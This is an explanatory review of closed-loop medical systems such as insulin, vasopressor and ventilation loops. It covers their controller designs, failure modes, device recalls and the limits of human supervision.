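# Closed-loop AI systems in medicine: alerts, override mechanisms and the risks of automated treatment

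## What a closed-loop system is and how it differs from decision support

A closed-loop medical system measures something in a patient, works out whether the treatment should change, makes any change itself and then measures again. The measurement can be blood glucose, blood pressure, oxygen saturation or the electrical rhythm of the heart. The treatment can be a drug, a gas or an electrical pulse. Decision support software instead shows a person a number, a warning or a suggested dose, and that person decides what to do and carries it out.

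Closed-loop control in medicine dates back to at least the 1950s. In that decade Bickford and others used the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, to control the delivery of anaesthetic vapour, according to *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Closed Loop Devices* (Wingert, Lee and Cannesson, 2021). *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) begins its history in the same decade, when Saxton's team attached a feedback controller to an iron lung to hold the carbon dioxide in two patients' breath steady. Today people with type 1 diabetes wear closed-loop systems around the clock.

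The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally defines closed-loop devices in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a non-binding guidance document for manufacturers. These devices automatically adjust or maintain a physiologic variable by delivering or removing "energy or article" (a drug or a gas, for instance), using feedback from a sensor that measures the patient. Some machines resemble closed loops but don't meet this definition. A ventilator that holds the oxygen fraction at the level a nurse sets has a feedback loop, but the loop regulates the machine and not the patient; von Platen and colleagues call this device-internal control. A target-controlled infusion pump delivers a drug automatically, but it bases the dose on an estimate of the drug concentration in the patient, calculated from a population-based model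 of how the drug spreads through the body. Wingert and colleagues class the pump as open-loop because no sensor measures the drug's actual effect.

### Once round the loop

Norepinephrine narrows blood vessels, which raises blood pressure. Anaesthetists infuse it during major surgery, but adjusting it by hand is slow. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, report that the response to a fall in pressure typically takes more than two minutes, and cite observations in which patients on norepinephrine spent about half their treatment time outside the intended range. Rinehart, Desebbe and colleagues (2022), in *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, used a laptop to adjust the infusion automatically in 12 patients having abdominal surgery.

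The sensor was a catheter in an artery at the wrist, connected to a monitor that sent the systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) to the laptop. The controller was a program on the laptop that compared the reading with a target of 130 mmHg and computed a new infusion rate. The actuator was an infusion pump that the laptop controlled. The patient was also part of the loop, because the infused drug tightened the blood vessels, the pressure rose, and the catheter measured the rise.

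Engineers use the term "disturbance" for anything else that changes the pressure. In abdominal surgery, disturbances include fluid shifts and compression of blood vessels. von Platen and colleagues point out that clinicians seldom change a target once they have set it, so a medical loop mainly has to bring the patient back to the target after disturbances.

Rinehart's pump changed its rate a median of 4.8 times a minute, and the median case spent four hours under automatic control, which comes to roughly 1,150 adjustments per operation. Pressure stayed within 10% of the target for 92.4% of the time and fell below that range for 1.8%. Nobody had to override the controller, and the backup pump never ran. The study showed that the loop can run, but with 12 patients, no comparison group and an investigator present throughout, it couldn't show that patients do better as a result.

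The controller in a closed-loop system acts on a sensor reading, which may differ from the quantity it represents. FDA gives the example of oxygen for newborns. The aim is to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so the device relies on a pulse oximeter. Any difference between the oximeter reading and the actual arterial saturation affects the treatment.

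The other is delay. Felippe and colleagues report that a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to affect blood pressure. (They also put the whole loop at 10 to 30 seconds in systems with an arterial catheter, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure unless the shorter one counts only the earliest sign of a response.) A controller that doesn't account for drug already given but not yet acting will keep adding more.

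### The same pump at four degrees of automation

Felippe and colleagues describe a range of supervision, from systems that give advice, to systems that wait for a clinician's confirmation, to highly autonomous systems with an emergency override. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, adds devices that act without giving the user time to intervene. Rinehart's laptop could run in any of these ways with almost no change to its controller.

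If the laptop were used for decision support, it would display a suggested infusion rate, and the anaesthetist would decide whether to accept it before setting the pump. A wrong suggestion would affect the patient only if the anaesthetist, who is already watching the patient, deliberately acted on it.

Decision support can use machine learning extensively. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026) evaluates *ZW-AA-001*, a Chinese system that combines rules for safety thresholds with neural networks that compute drug rates. Researchers ran it on the records of 1,008 past operations and compared its recommendations with what the anaesthetists had done. Overall agreement was 73.3%, but it was between 17.4% and 29.8% for atropine, ephedrine and urapidil, which correct heart rate and blood pressure. The recommendations didn't affect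 any patient's treatment. A disagreement isn't necessarily the software's mistake, but in a closed loop each one would have meant a dose given or withheld. The records also showed only the results of the anaesthetists' choices, so the software never had to respond to a blood pressure that its own earlier doses had produced, as a closed-loop controller constantly does.

In a semi-closed loop, the laptop would load each new rate into the pump, and the pump would wait for someone to press a button. The patient's safety would then depend on the anaesthetist glancing at every change before approving it. At 4.8 changes a minute, that means a glance every 12 or 13 seconds for four hours, alongside everything else an anaesthetist does. A designer would instead make the changes fewer and larger, or ask for confirmation only of the big ones, and would give up some of the speed that made automation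 attractive. Felippe and colleagues make the same trade-off explicit, noting that confirmation reduces some risks of automation but can bring back the delay and the workload.

Rinehart's team ran a supervised closed loop. People chose the target, the software decided on each change, and the pump delivered it. An investigator, who was not the anaesthetist in charge of the case, watched the system. An error reaches the patient before the supervisor sees it, so the first safeguard is in the software, which capped both the infusion rate and how fast the rate could change. The second is the supervisor, who has to notice the problem, understand it and stop the pump.

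How much protection such a cap gives depends on what it limits. In *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, a trial in intensive care, the controller could change the infusion rate by up to 20% every seven minutes without human oversight. Five consecutive maximum increases would raise the rate to about two and a half times its starting level within half an hour, unless another limit applied.

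In the last arrangement, nobody can interrupt the system in time. RAPS gives the example of a machine-learning robot for eye surgery, where taking the human out of the loop may be safer because the user's awareness and decision-making capacity are limited. Supervision then consists of continuous oversight and a periodic review of results, for single patients or whole groups. Because the review comes after the event, only safeguards built into the system can stop an error from reaching the patient.

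The blood-pressure pump can end up running unsupervised without anyone having decided that it should. If the same laptop is at a bedside at night and the only nurse is busy two rooms away, there is still a stop button, but nobody is there to press it. The degree of automation therefore depends on who is present and how quickly the treatment can do harm, as well as on the device.

The level of automation also varies within a single device. FDA defines it by the user's involvement in "a particular decision" and asks manufacturers to state whether the device also determines the target, a decision that Rinehart's team kept for people. In insulin systems, for example, the wearer usually tells the system about a meal, but the system adjusts insulin through the night while the wearer is asleep.

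### The main kinds of closed loop

Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, report that marketed systems commonly adjust the dose every five minutes. Users must still enter the carbohydrate in a meal, except with the iLet, which needs only a rough announcement that a meal is coming. The industry calls such systems hybrid.

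In closed-loop anaesthesia, the controller usually adjusts doses of propofol and remifentanil according to an index of sedation derived from the EEG. Wingert and colleagues counted about 20 studies but wrote in 2021 that most anaesthetists did not yet use closed loops in their daily practice.

The ventilation loops on the market include several that adjust inhaled oxygen for newborns. As of von Platen's 2020 review, all the systems that regulate carbon dioxide were still at proof of concept. Blood-pressure loops, like Rinehart's, give norepinephrine or a related drug, and fluid loops give extra fluid when measurements of the heart's output indicate that it is needed.

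A closed-loop brain stimulator records brain activity and adjusts its electrical pulses in response. FDA considers its guidance partly applicable to implanted stimulators, because long-term implants raise additional questions.

An implanted defibrillator is a clear example of a closed-loop system that acts without human intervention. It continuously monitors the heart's electrical signals and delivers pacing or a shock when they meet preset criteria (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026, *Closed-Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management*).

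### What is inside the controller

The simplest controllers follow fixed rules. One early system for caesarean sections infused phenylephrine, another drug that narrows blood vessels, at 100 micrograms a minute whenever systolic pressure was below the patient's baseline and stopped whenever it was above. Felippe and colleagues report that 94.6% of readings fell within 20% of the target, though the pressure oscillated, as it tends to under on–off control. Rules can include more clinical reasoning, as in a later system that treated low pressure with phenylephrine if the heart rate was 60 or more and with ephedrine if it was slower. Fuzzy logic is a variant without sharp thresholds, so a pressure can count as partly "low" and partly "normal" and the dose shifts gradually between the two rules.

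Proportional control scales the treatment to the size of the error. In one phenylephrine system, the infusion rate in millilitres an hour was (10 − error) × 3, where the error was the percentage deviation of blood pressure from the target. The rate was limited to between 0 and 60. The pump ran at 30 when pressure was at the target, rose to 60 when it was 10% low and stopped when it was 10% high.

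Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms. *Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure*, a feasibility study in dogs, sets the infusion rate in this form:

rate = Kp × (e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt)

Here e is the gap between target and measured pressure. The integral adds up the gap over time, so the controller eventually corrects a small shortfall that persists. The derivative responds to how fast the gap is growing or closing. Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that engineers tune. The dog study also amplified e when pressure was too low. Its formula counts a pressure 10 mmHg too low as a gap of about 20, and one 10 mmHg too high as a gap of 10, so the pump corrects low pressure more aggressively. This difference is a clinical judgement, and it's easy to miss if one looks only at the type of controller.

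PID responds after the variable has started to move, which is a problem with insulin because it takes 10 to 15 minutes to begin working under the skin and one to two hours to peak. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to predict glucose, most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead in insulin systems. At each step it calculates the series of doses that would keep glucose closest to the target within set limits, gives only the first dose, and recalculates with the next reading. Its weakness is that the model may not fit the patient. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised crossover study in which a personalised predictive controller kept glucose in range 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for PID, with no significant difference in time spent too low.

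A learned controller derives its rule from data through machine learning. Reinforcement learning attracts the most research interest. In this method, software tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Trial and error on live patients is unacceptable, and AbuBaha and colleagues cite only computational studies of reinforcement learning for the heart and circulation. For insulin, a neural network has been tested in a small human trial. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report a pilot crossover study in which time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with an established predictive controller, and the network needed a sixth of the computation. This is a good result for running a pump on a small chip, but it gives no reason to think the learned controller treats people better.

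The systems that treat patients today, together with the blood-pressure loops from published trials, mostly rely on the older methods:

| System | Controller | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1, Control-IQ (insulin) | Model predictive control | Galeano and colleagues |
| MiniMed 780G (insulin) | PID | Galeano and colleagues |
| MD-Logic (insulin) | Fuzzy logic | Galeano and colleagues |
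| AVEA-CLiO2, CLAC, SPOC (oxygen for newborns) | Developed from rule-based, expert-system and adaptive controllers respectively | von Platen and colleagues |
| Implanted defibrillators | Preset rules | AbuBaha and colleagues |
| Norepinephrine loops in surgical and intensive-care studies | PID, usually with fixed safety limits | Felippe and colleagues |

The last row has at least one exception, since the septic shock trial used fuzzy logic. An adaptive controller changes its own settings to suit the patient. The iLet, for example, starts with only the patient's body weight and adapts from there. Engineers can write the procedure for adapting by hand.

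The statement by Wingert and colleagues that most closed-loop systems in practice use reinforcement learning looks wrong. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, are closer to correct when they say that closed-loop devices may or may not contain adaptive machine learning. In heart-rhythm care, the two have rarely been combined so far. AbuBaha and colleagues find that most deployed AI there only issues alerts or risk scores, while the defibrillators that do act follow preset rules. A buyer who hears that a closed-loop device "uses AI" should ask which part was machine-learned, because that affects what can be checked. FDA notes that a model-based design can make a controller more transparent and easier to evaluate. For a learned controller, it asks for a description of the training process and the patients behind the data. Beyond that, it invites the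 manufacturer to discuss the test plan.

### Hard cases

The same sepsis risk score could be used in three systems with different degrees of automation. In the first, a hospital's software orders a blood test when the score passes a threshold. FDA's definition doesn't cover this system because it delivers nothing to the patient. In the second, the software orders an antibiotic, so it has made the treatment decision, but a nurse still has to give the drug. This is closest to a semi-closed loop, and the protection it offers depends on whether the nurse has the freedom and time to question the order. In the third, the order goes directly to a pump and the software recalculates the score from the patient's response, which closes the loop.

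A pump that only suspends insulin stops delivery when the glucose reading is low or falling towards low, and resumes it later. Although it just withholds a drug, it is a closed loop with an on–off controller, because FDA's wording requires only that the device automatically adjust drug delivery on the basis of a sensor. Unlike pumps that can also increase delivery, it cannot give extra insulin in response to a sensor reading. A falsely low reading can still leave the wearer short of insulin.

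A system that requires a person to confirm each proposal is formally a semi-closed loop, but if that person always presses the button, it may work as a closed loop with a delay. A log of 1,000 proposals and 1,000 confirmations isn't enough to tell, because either excellent proposals or automation bias, the habit of believing the machine without checking, could produce it. The time between proposal and confirmation is more informative. Someone who confirms within half a second has not looked at the blood-pressure trace. In that case, a risk analysis should not count the button as a barrier, and should treat the delay as a disadvantage.

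A language-model agent that renews prescriptions fits these categories worst. It is text-generating software with access to the patient's record and the ability to send a renewal to the pharmacy. If it renews without a clinician's approval, it isn't decision support, because no clinician decides. It also isn't a closed loop in FDA's sense, because it has no sensor on the patient and doesn't deliver the drug; a pharmacist dispenses the tablets and the patient swallows them. It most resembles the target-controlled infusion pump, which also acts on an estimate and never measures the result.

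If the agent also reads blood-pressure values that patients send from home and changes the dose to match, it creates a feedback loop with a cycle of weeks, in which the patient acts as the actuator. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a meta-analysis of hospital trials, includes only systems with continuous or near-continuous monitoring, so this one would not qualify. The slow cycle leaves plenty of time to intervene, but nobody is at the bedside to notice the need, and a wrong dose can continue until the next reading or appointment. Whether the pharmacist checks the dose or assumes that a doctor already has matters more to the patient than where the law draws the line between advice and device.

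## Finding the ways an automatic loop can harm a patient

A closed loop harms a patient mainly by delivering too much treatment or too little. In a hazard analysis, the analyst starts from those two outcomes and looks for their possible causes. The easiest way to avoid missing a cause is to follow the signal round the loop, from the sensor to the controller to the pump and into the patient. At each point they ask what dose would result if the signal there were too high, too low, late or absent.

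The FDA wants manufacturers to submit a list of hazardous situations, with the risk from each and what they did about it. The FDA groups the causes by whether they come from the patient, the device or the way people use the device. The last group includes supervision errors, such as trusting the device too much.

The same fault can have opposite effects in different loops. A falsely high glucose reading makes an insulin pump give too much, while a falsely high blood pressure reading makes a norepinephrine pump give too little. Harm also develops at different speeds. An insulin overdose can make someone unconscious within an hour or two, while a lack of insulin usually takes longer to become dangerous. An analysis copied from one device to another can therefore be wrong about both whether a fault causes overdose or underdose and how quickly it becomes dangerous.

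### The sensor

Felippe and colleagues divide the threats to sensor data into artefact, drift and delay.

An artefact is a brief false reading that doesn't correspond to anything in the circulation or the brain. It can occur when a patient moves, a nurse flushes the arterial line, or a surgeon's electric cautery disturbs the EEG. In the early on–off phenylephrine system, monitoring failures forced an interruption in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering spoiled the cuff readings. Software can reject values that are impossible or change impossibly fast. This adds some delay, because a real collapse in blood pressure looks like an artefact for the first few seconds.

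Drift is an error that builds up slowly. Each reading is plausible, so a range check doesn't catch the error, and the controller holds the patient at the wrong level. A constant offset has the same effect. If someone raises the bed by 10 cm without moving the pressure transducer on its pole, the reading goes up by 7 or 8 mmHg. A loop with a target of 130 mmHg will then hold the true pressure at about 122 and display 130.

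Finger cuffs measure blood pressure without a catheter, but they depend on blood flow in the finger, and vasopressors narrow the vessels there. In a closed loop, the drug can therefore degrade the measurement that controls it, most of all when the patient needs a high dose.

A reading can also fail to arrive. The simplest response is to keep using the last value, which Felippe and colleagues accept for very short gaps. During a long gap, the controller keeps treating the patient based on a pressure reading that is minutes old.

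FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough to be used alone may not be accurate enough for a closed loop. A nurse who sees an odd reading can check the patient before acting, but a controller acts on the reading unless someone has programmed it to catch implausible ones. Pulse oximeters are also less accurate at low saturations, when accuracy matters most for a loop that controls a newborn's oxygen.

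### One false reading, worked through

Suppose that a person's true glucose is 100 mg/dL but the sensor reads 170. The target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The controller calculates:

dose = (170 − 110) / 50 = 1.2 units

The insulin will lower the true glucose by 1.2 × 50 = 60 mg/dL, from 100 to 40. The correct dose was zero, because glucose was already below the target. Clinicians call anything under 70 mg/dL low and treat anything under 54 as serious. At 40, a person may be confused or pass out.

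The example assumes that glucose would otherwise have stayed at 100, with no food, no exercise and no earlier insulin still working, and that a unit lowers glucose by 50 at every level. It also assumes that the controller gives the whole correction at once, with no dose cap or automatic shut-off, and that nobody notices the fall and eats to correct it. Real systems differ on most of these points, usually in ways that make the result less severe.

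How long the error lasts matters more than any of them. If the controller spreads the 1.2 units over an hour in 12 steps of 0.1, a false reading that lasts ten minutes leads to only two steps. Those 0.2 units lower glucose by 10 mg/dL and probably do no harm. If the sensor keeps reading 70 too high, the small steps only slow the fall. The controller keeps giving insulin until the sensor shows the target of 110, and by then the true value is 40. A low-glucose alarm set at 70 does not sound because it relies on the same sensor.

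Whether the alarm sounds also depends on the kind of sensor error. If the sensor read 1.7 times the true value, instead of a fixed 70 too high, a true 40 would appear as 68, just low enough to trigger the alarm. An analysis that lists the fault only as "sensor inaccurate" therefore doesn't establish whether the alarm works.

A similar fault has occurred in a marketed sensor. In July 2024 Abbott recalled three lots of its FreeStyle Libre 3 because some sensors could give falsely high glucose readings. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* warns that these readings could lead to severe low blood sugar, and lists two injuries and no deaths.

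A much larger action in November 2025 concerned the opposite error. Abbott (2025) announced that some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings, and traced the fault to one production line. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States. Abbott had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events (57 in the US) and seven deaths (none in the US) "potentially associated" with the fault. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026.

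Both notices describe people making wrong decisions themselves, by eating too much carbohydrate or by skipping or delaying insulin. Neither gives the number of injured people who had a pump connected to the sensor, so the seven deaths should not be read as deaths from closed-loop treatment. But *The easy choice for your patients using AID systems*, an Abbott brochure for clinicians, promotes the Libre 3 Plus for automated insulin delivery, so controllers do use the affected model. A falsely low reading would make a controller reduce or stop insulin, and the person's glucose would rise.

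Manufacturing faults also matter for the analysis. Such a fault affects many patients in the same weeks, and a replacement sensor from the same batch may have it too, so sensor faults can't all be treated as rare, independent events.

### The controller: delay, oscillation and windup

A controller whose arithmetic is correct can still give an overdose if it ignores the delay before a drug acts. If the same person has a true glucose of 170 mg/dL and an accurate sensor, the right dose is 1.2 units. Insulin takes at least ten minutes to start working, so a naive controller that recalculates every five minutes would still get second and third readings of about 170, and would give another 1.2 units each time. The total of 3.6 units is enough to lower glucose by 180 mg/dL, more than the person has. Insulin controllers avoid this by tracking the insulin already given and subtracting what has yet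 to act from each new dose.

In a blood-pressure loop, the same mistake tends to produce oscillation. When pressure falls, the controller raises the infusion, then raises it again because the first increase has not yet taken effect. Once both increases take effect, pressure overshoots. The controller then cuts the infusion with the same lag, and pressure overshoots in the other direction. Whether the swings die out or grow depends on how strongly the controller reacts and how long the delay is.

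Every part of the chain adds to the delay, including the monitor, filter, network and pump. Felippe and colleagues point out that a controller tested with one monitor and pump may become unsafe with another pair that responds more slowly. Dose timing also matters. In a comparison they cite, a phenylephrine controller had a median error of 4.38% when it gave a bolus once a minute and 5.39% when it infused the drug continuously. They think the boluses did better because their timing matched the once-a-minute cuff readings.

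Summary figures can hide oscillation. A pressure that swings between the top and bottom of the acceptable range scores 100% for time in range.

Integral windup affects controllers that add up past error, such as PID controllers. The sum becomes dangerous when the controller keeps adding to it while unable to act.

Suppose someone leaves a tap closed on a norepinephrine line for five minutes, and blood pressure stays 20 mmHg below target throughout. The controller's integral grows by 20 × 5 = 100 mmHg-minutes. Someone then opens the tap, the drug reaches the patient, and pressure returns to target. The gap is now zero, but the 100 mmHg-minutes added to the integral still drive the pump above the rate the patient needs. Only readings above target reduce the integral, so it returns to its starting value only after pressure has been too high for a while, for example 20 mmHg above target for another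 five minutes.

Windup can also occur when a pump is running at its maximum rate, or when data are missing and the controller keeps counting the last low reading. The usual fix is to freeze the accumulated error whenever the controller's commands can't take effect, but this works only if the controller can detect the problem. A pump at its limit is easy to detect, but a closed tap may not be. Dose caps need the same protection, because otherwise the controller can keep accumulating error while the dose is capped.

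Rule-based controllers avoid integral windup, but their rules can be designed for less frequent adjustments than the software makes. FDA gives the example of a dosing table from a clinical study in which staff adjusted the infusion once an hour. Software that applies the table every minute can change the infusion many times before the first change has had its effect.

### A more elaborate controller that did worse

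DIVA (double intravenous vasopressor automated system) treats low blood pressure during caesarean sections, choosing between phenylephrine and ephedrine according to heart rate. In an earlier trial, it reduced low blood pressure compared with standard care, but almost 40% of the women still had at least one episode, so its developers built an advanced version, ADIVA.

ADIVA differed from DIVA in three ways. It began giving small doses when pressure was still as much as 10% above the woman's baseline, while DIVA waited for it to drop to baseline. When pressure fell below 80% of baseline, ADIVA gave 75 micrograms of phenylephrine instead of 50. It also measured the trend over the previous ten seconds and, if pressure was falling, injected the drug in 4.5 to 13.5 seconds, while DIVA always took 30.

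In *Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension*, Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) randomised women at a Singapore hospital to one of two systems and analysed data from 94 of them. Both systems used a continuous finger-cuff monitor.

| Measure | ADIVA | DIVA |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error from baseline | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| Wobble (fluctuation around each woman's own median error) | 8.3% | 6.3% |
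| Readings below 80% of baseline | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Readings above 120% of baseline (calculated from the trial's counts) | 17.0% | 9.4% |
| Women with any reading below 80% | 78.3% | 83.3% |

The difference in the trial's main outcome (the last row) was not statistically significant, but the differences in error and wobble were. They are also stronger evidence than the shares of readings, which for each group pool more than 125,000 readings from fewer than 50 women.

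Most of the extra error was on the high side. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because the controller gives a vasopressor early, when a woman's pressure is still above baseline, and delivers it rapidly. They suggest the extra low readings occurred because pressure sometimes fell during a dose or the ten-second lockout after it, when the system couldn't respond. Felippe and colleagues put more weight on the trend calculation. They think ADIVA treated some of the noise in the finger-cuff signal as a real fall in pressure and sped up in response.

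The trial can't show which explanation is right because ADIVA differed from DIVA in all three ways at once. The women on ADIVA also received less phenylephrine (a median of 100 micrograms against 150), so overdosing doesn't fully explain the result. A trial that added only the trend rule would test Felippe's account properly. Even so, three reasonable changes together made control less accurate, and nobody could have predicted that by reading the rules.

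The trial's results for pH in blood from the umbilical artery are not reliable evidence of a benefit from ADIVA. The trial reports a significantly higher average pH with ADIVA, 6.9 compared with 5.8. A normal value is a little above 7.2, and no group of healthy newborns averages 5.8. Missing samples entered as zeros would produce numbers like these.

The share of women with low blood pressure was about 40% in the earlier DIVA trial and 83% in the later one. Tan and colleagues think this may be because the earlier trial recorded pressure once a minute and the later one recorded it continuously. If they are right, a loop that measures once a minute misses many brief drops in pressure, and anyone who judges the loop by its own log will miss them too.

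### The actuator and the connections

The patient may not get the dose that the controller orders. Pumps have a maximum rate and a start-up delay, and their measured accuracy depends on the length of the measurement period. A pump that delivers the right total over an hour may still be well off in any one minute, which matters if the controller adjusts it every minute. FDA wants manufacturers to show that a pump is accurate over periods no longer than the interval between the controller's updates.

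Connection failures are less visible. Felippe and colleagues found two studies that documented communication failures between the controller and the pump, which they link to third-party drivers and mismatched protocols. Dose changes came late or not at all. If the link drops and the pump keeps running at the last rate, the patient continues to receive a dose chosen for an earlier state. Unit errors can also cause harm. Norepinephrine rates may be in micrograms per minute or in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and confusing the two for a 70 kg patient changes the dose 70-fold. FDA's list also includes cyberattacks and changes that a supplier makes to a component without considering how they affect the loop.

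Two recalls of Omnipod insulin pumps in 2026 show that an actuator can fail without the controller detecting it. An Omnipod "Pod" is a small disposable pump that sticks to the skin. The Omnipod 5 forms a closed loop with a glucose sensor.

The March recall covered certain lots of the Omnipod 5, made by Insulet. A small tear in the tubing inside the Pod could let insulin leak into the casing instead of flowing into the body. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks* put the first count at 18 serious cases. Insulet then added more lots, and by 17 April the number of serious injuries had risen to 476, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice of that month. Some of that rise may come from people reporting injuries once they had heard of the fault.

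In the separate May action, the tear was just above the skin in the cannula, the thin tube that carries insulin into the body. Insulet said the action covered about 7 million Pods, of which about 60% were already used or expired. The affected lots included two older Omnipod models that don't adjust insulin automatically. FDA's July notice, *Insulin Pump Recall*, lists 24 serious injuries but doesn't divide them by model, so it doesn't show how many of the injured people were using a closed loop.

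A leak of either kind misleads the controller. Glucose rises, the controller orders more insulin, and much of that leaks out too. The sensor is working, and the pump may record every dose as delivered. In some cases the Omnipod 5 gives an alert because glucose isn't responding to added insulin. This is a sensible check because it compares what the controller ordered with what happened in the body. But the FDA warns that either fault may occur without an alert. A controller that reduces new doses to account for insulin yet to act could make matters worse by counting insulin that never reached the patient, though the notices include no reports of this.

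| Action | What failed | What a controller would do | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3, July 2024 (FDA) | Sensor reads falsely high | Give too much insulin | 2 injuries, no deaths |
| Libre 3 and 3 Plus, November 2025 (FDA) | Sensor reads falsely low | Give too little insulin | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths, to 7 January 2026 |
| Omnipod 5, March 2026 (FDA) | Tubing inside the Pod tears | Order more insulin, which leaks | 476 serious injuries, no deaths, to 17 April 2026 |
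| Omnipod 5, DASH and Eros, May 2026 (FDA) | Cannula tears above the skin | Order more insulin, which leaks (Omnipod 5 only) | 24 serious injuries, no deaths, to 20 May 2026 |

All four are hardware failures, and none of the notices lists a dosing algorithm as the cause. A better controller would not have fixed the tubing or the sensors, although better software might have detected the problem sooner. In the ADIVA trial, by contrast, nothing broke and the controller followed its rules. Some faults fall between these two types. Tandem Mobi pumps, for example, were recalled in November 2026 because, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), they can falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin.

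### Changes in the patient

A loop with an accurate sensor, a working pump and correct arithmetic can still overdose someone whose response to the drug has changed. The person in the earlier example has a true glucose of 170 and a target of 110, and needs 1.2 units of insulin if each unit lowers glucose by 50. After hard exercise, the body may respond more strongly to insulin. If each unit now lowers glucose by 100, the same 1.2 units will lower it by 120, to 50.

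The FDA asks manufacturers to consider differences between patients as well as changes within one patient, such as advancing disease, rising or falling sensitivity to a drug, and daily rhythms. Other treatments, meals, movement and posture also matter. The analysis should cover the worst cases the device could plausibly encounter. A learned controller also needs training data from patients like those who will use the device, because a patient unlike any in the data may respond in ways the controller was not trained to handle.

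The treatment may also affect something that the loop doesn't measure. Opioids slow breathing, and anaesthetics lower blood pressure. A controller that adjusts these drugs according to an EEG index can keep the index on target while the patient breathes too little. A clinician adjusting them by hand would normally look at more than one number, and the FDA asks manufacturers to state where their device uses less information than standard care does.

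### Several loops on one patient

Two loops that work well separately can disturb each other. In *Fully automated life support*, Klingert, Peter and colleagues (2018) ran five loops at once on three healthy, anaesthetised pigs for 72 hours each. The loops controlled fluid, glucose, calcium, blood acidity and exhaled carbon dioxide. Under the protocol, nobody could adjust the settings.

The pigs stayed stable, and the autopsies found no damage. Glucose was within the normal range in 98% of measurements, but calcium was in range in only 73%. The fluid loop caused some of these deviations. When it gave more fluid, blood calcium fell, and the calcium loop corrected the fall late because it relied on a blood sample taken every two hours. When the fluid loop gave less, glucose rose because there was less fluid to dilute the glucose solution that another pump was infusing.

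Simply turning the animal could trigger an interaction between the controllers, because the fluid loop detected a much greater need for fluid when the pigs lay on their backs than when they lay on their sides. Klingert and colleagues conclude that such controllers need to exchange information. The study used three healthy pigs, so it can't show how often interactions would harm sick people, but it does show that they occur even under easy conditions.

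FDA gives the example of a patient with one loop for blood pressure and another for depth of anaesthesia. If interference makes the EEG index read too high, as if the patient were waking, the anaesthesia loop gives more propofol, which lowers blood pressure. The pressure loop then gives more norepinephrine, and pressure returns to target. The patient is receiving too much of both drugs. Without the second loop, the falling pressure might have led someone to notice the excess propofol.

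### Masking

A closed loop can hide a patient's deterioration even when every part of it works properly. For example, a patient may be bleeding slowly after an operation. If a nurse controls the norepinephrine by hand, blood pressure drifts down until the monitor's alarm sounds and someone comes to find out why. If a closed loop controls it, the loop responds to each small fall by slightly increasing the infusion, which restores the pressure. Over two hours, the infusion rate might rise from 3 to 12 micrograms a minute while the pressure stays flat, so the low-pressure alarm never sounds.

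Norepinephrine doesn't replace lost blood, and by narrowing the vessels it can leave some organs with too little blood. When the pump reaches its maximum rate or the vessels can't narrow any further, pressure falls quickly. Without the loop, the alarm would have sounded when the patient had lost far less blood.

An oxygen loop can hold a newborn's saturation at 92% while the lungs get worse and the inspired oxygen climbs from 30% to 60%. An insulin loop can partly meet the extra need for insulin that an infection causes. In both cases, the warning sign is the rising dose rather than a change in the vital sign. A nurse who had turned up an infusion four times in an hour would know that something was wrong. When the loop makes the same changes, the only evidence of them is in the pump's record.

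The closest FDA comes to describing masking is "loss of situational awareness", meaning that users know less about the patient's state because the device has taken over deciding and acting. Masking is a harder problem than inattention, since even a nurse who watches the blood-pressure monitor constantly will see a normal value. The argument for masking is based on how feedback works rather than a count of injured patients, so how much harm it causes is uncertain. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, because the loop is designed to cancel out disturbances.

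A hazard analysis can address masking by listing the illnesses and injuries that the loop would compensate for and estimating how long it could do so. It should then identify which measurements would still change during that time. For the bleeding patient, these could be a rising heart rate, a falling urine output or haemoglobin level, and the infusion rate.

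## How well people supervise automatic treatment

A rising infusion rate can reveal a hidden bleed only if somebody notices it and works out what it means. Manufacturers and hospitals often rely on a nurse or doctor to do this, and a risk analysis may treat that person as the last barrier between a fault and the patient. Psychologists have studied people in this role in aircraft and factories for decades. Experiments with clinicians are newer and mostly test how they respond to a machine's advice, which is easier than supervising a machine that acts.

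### How a supervisor misses a fault

Automation bias, or trusting a machine without checking it, can make a false reading seem confirmed. Suppose a clot partly blocks an arterial catheter, so the monitor shows a falsely low blood pressure and the pump gives more norepinephrine. The nurse takes the pump's response as confirmation of the low reading, although the pump is responding only to that reading. A cuff on the other arm would have shown a normal pressure.

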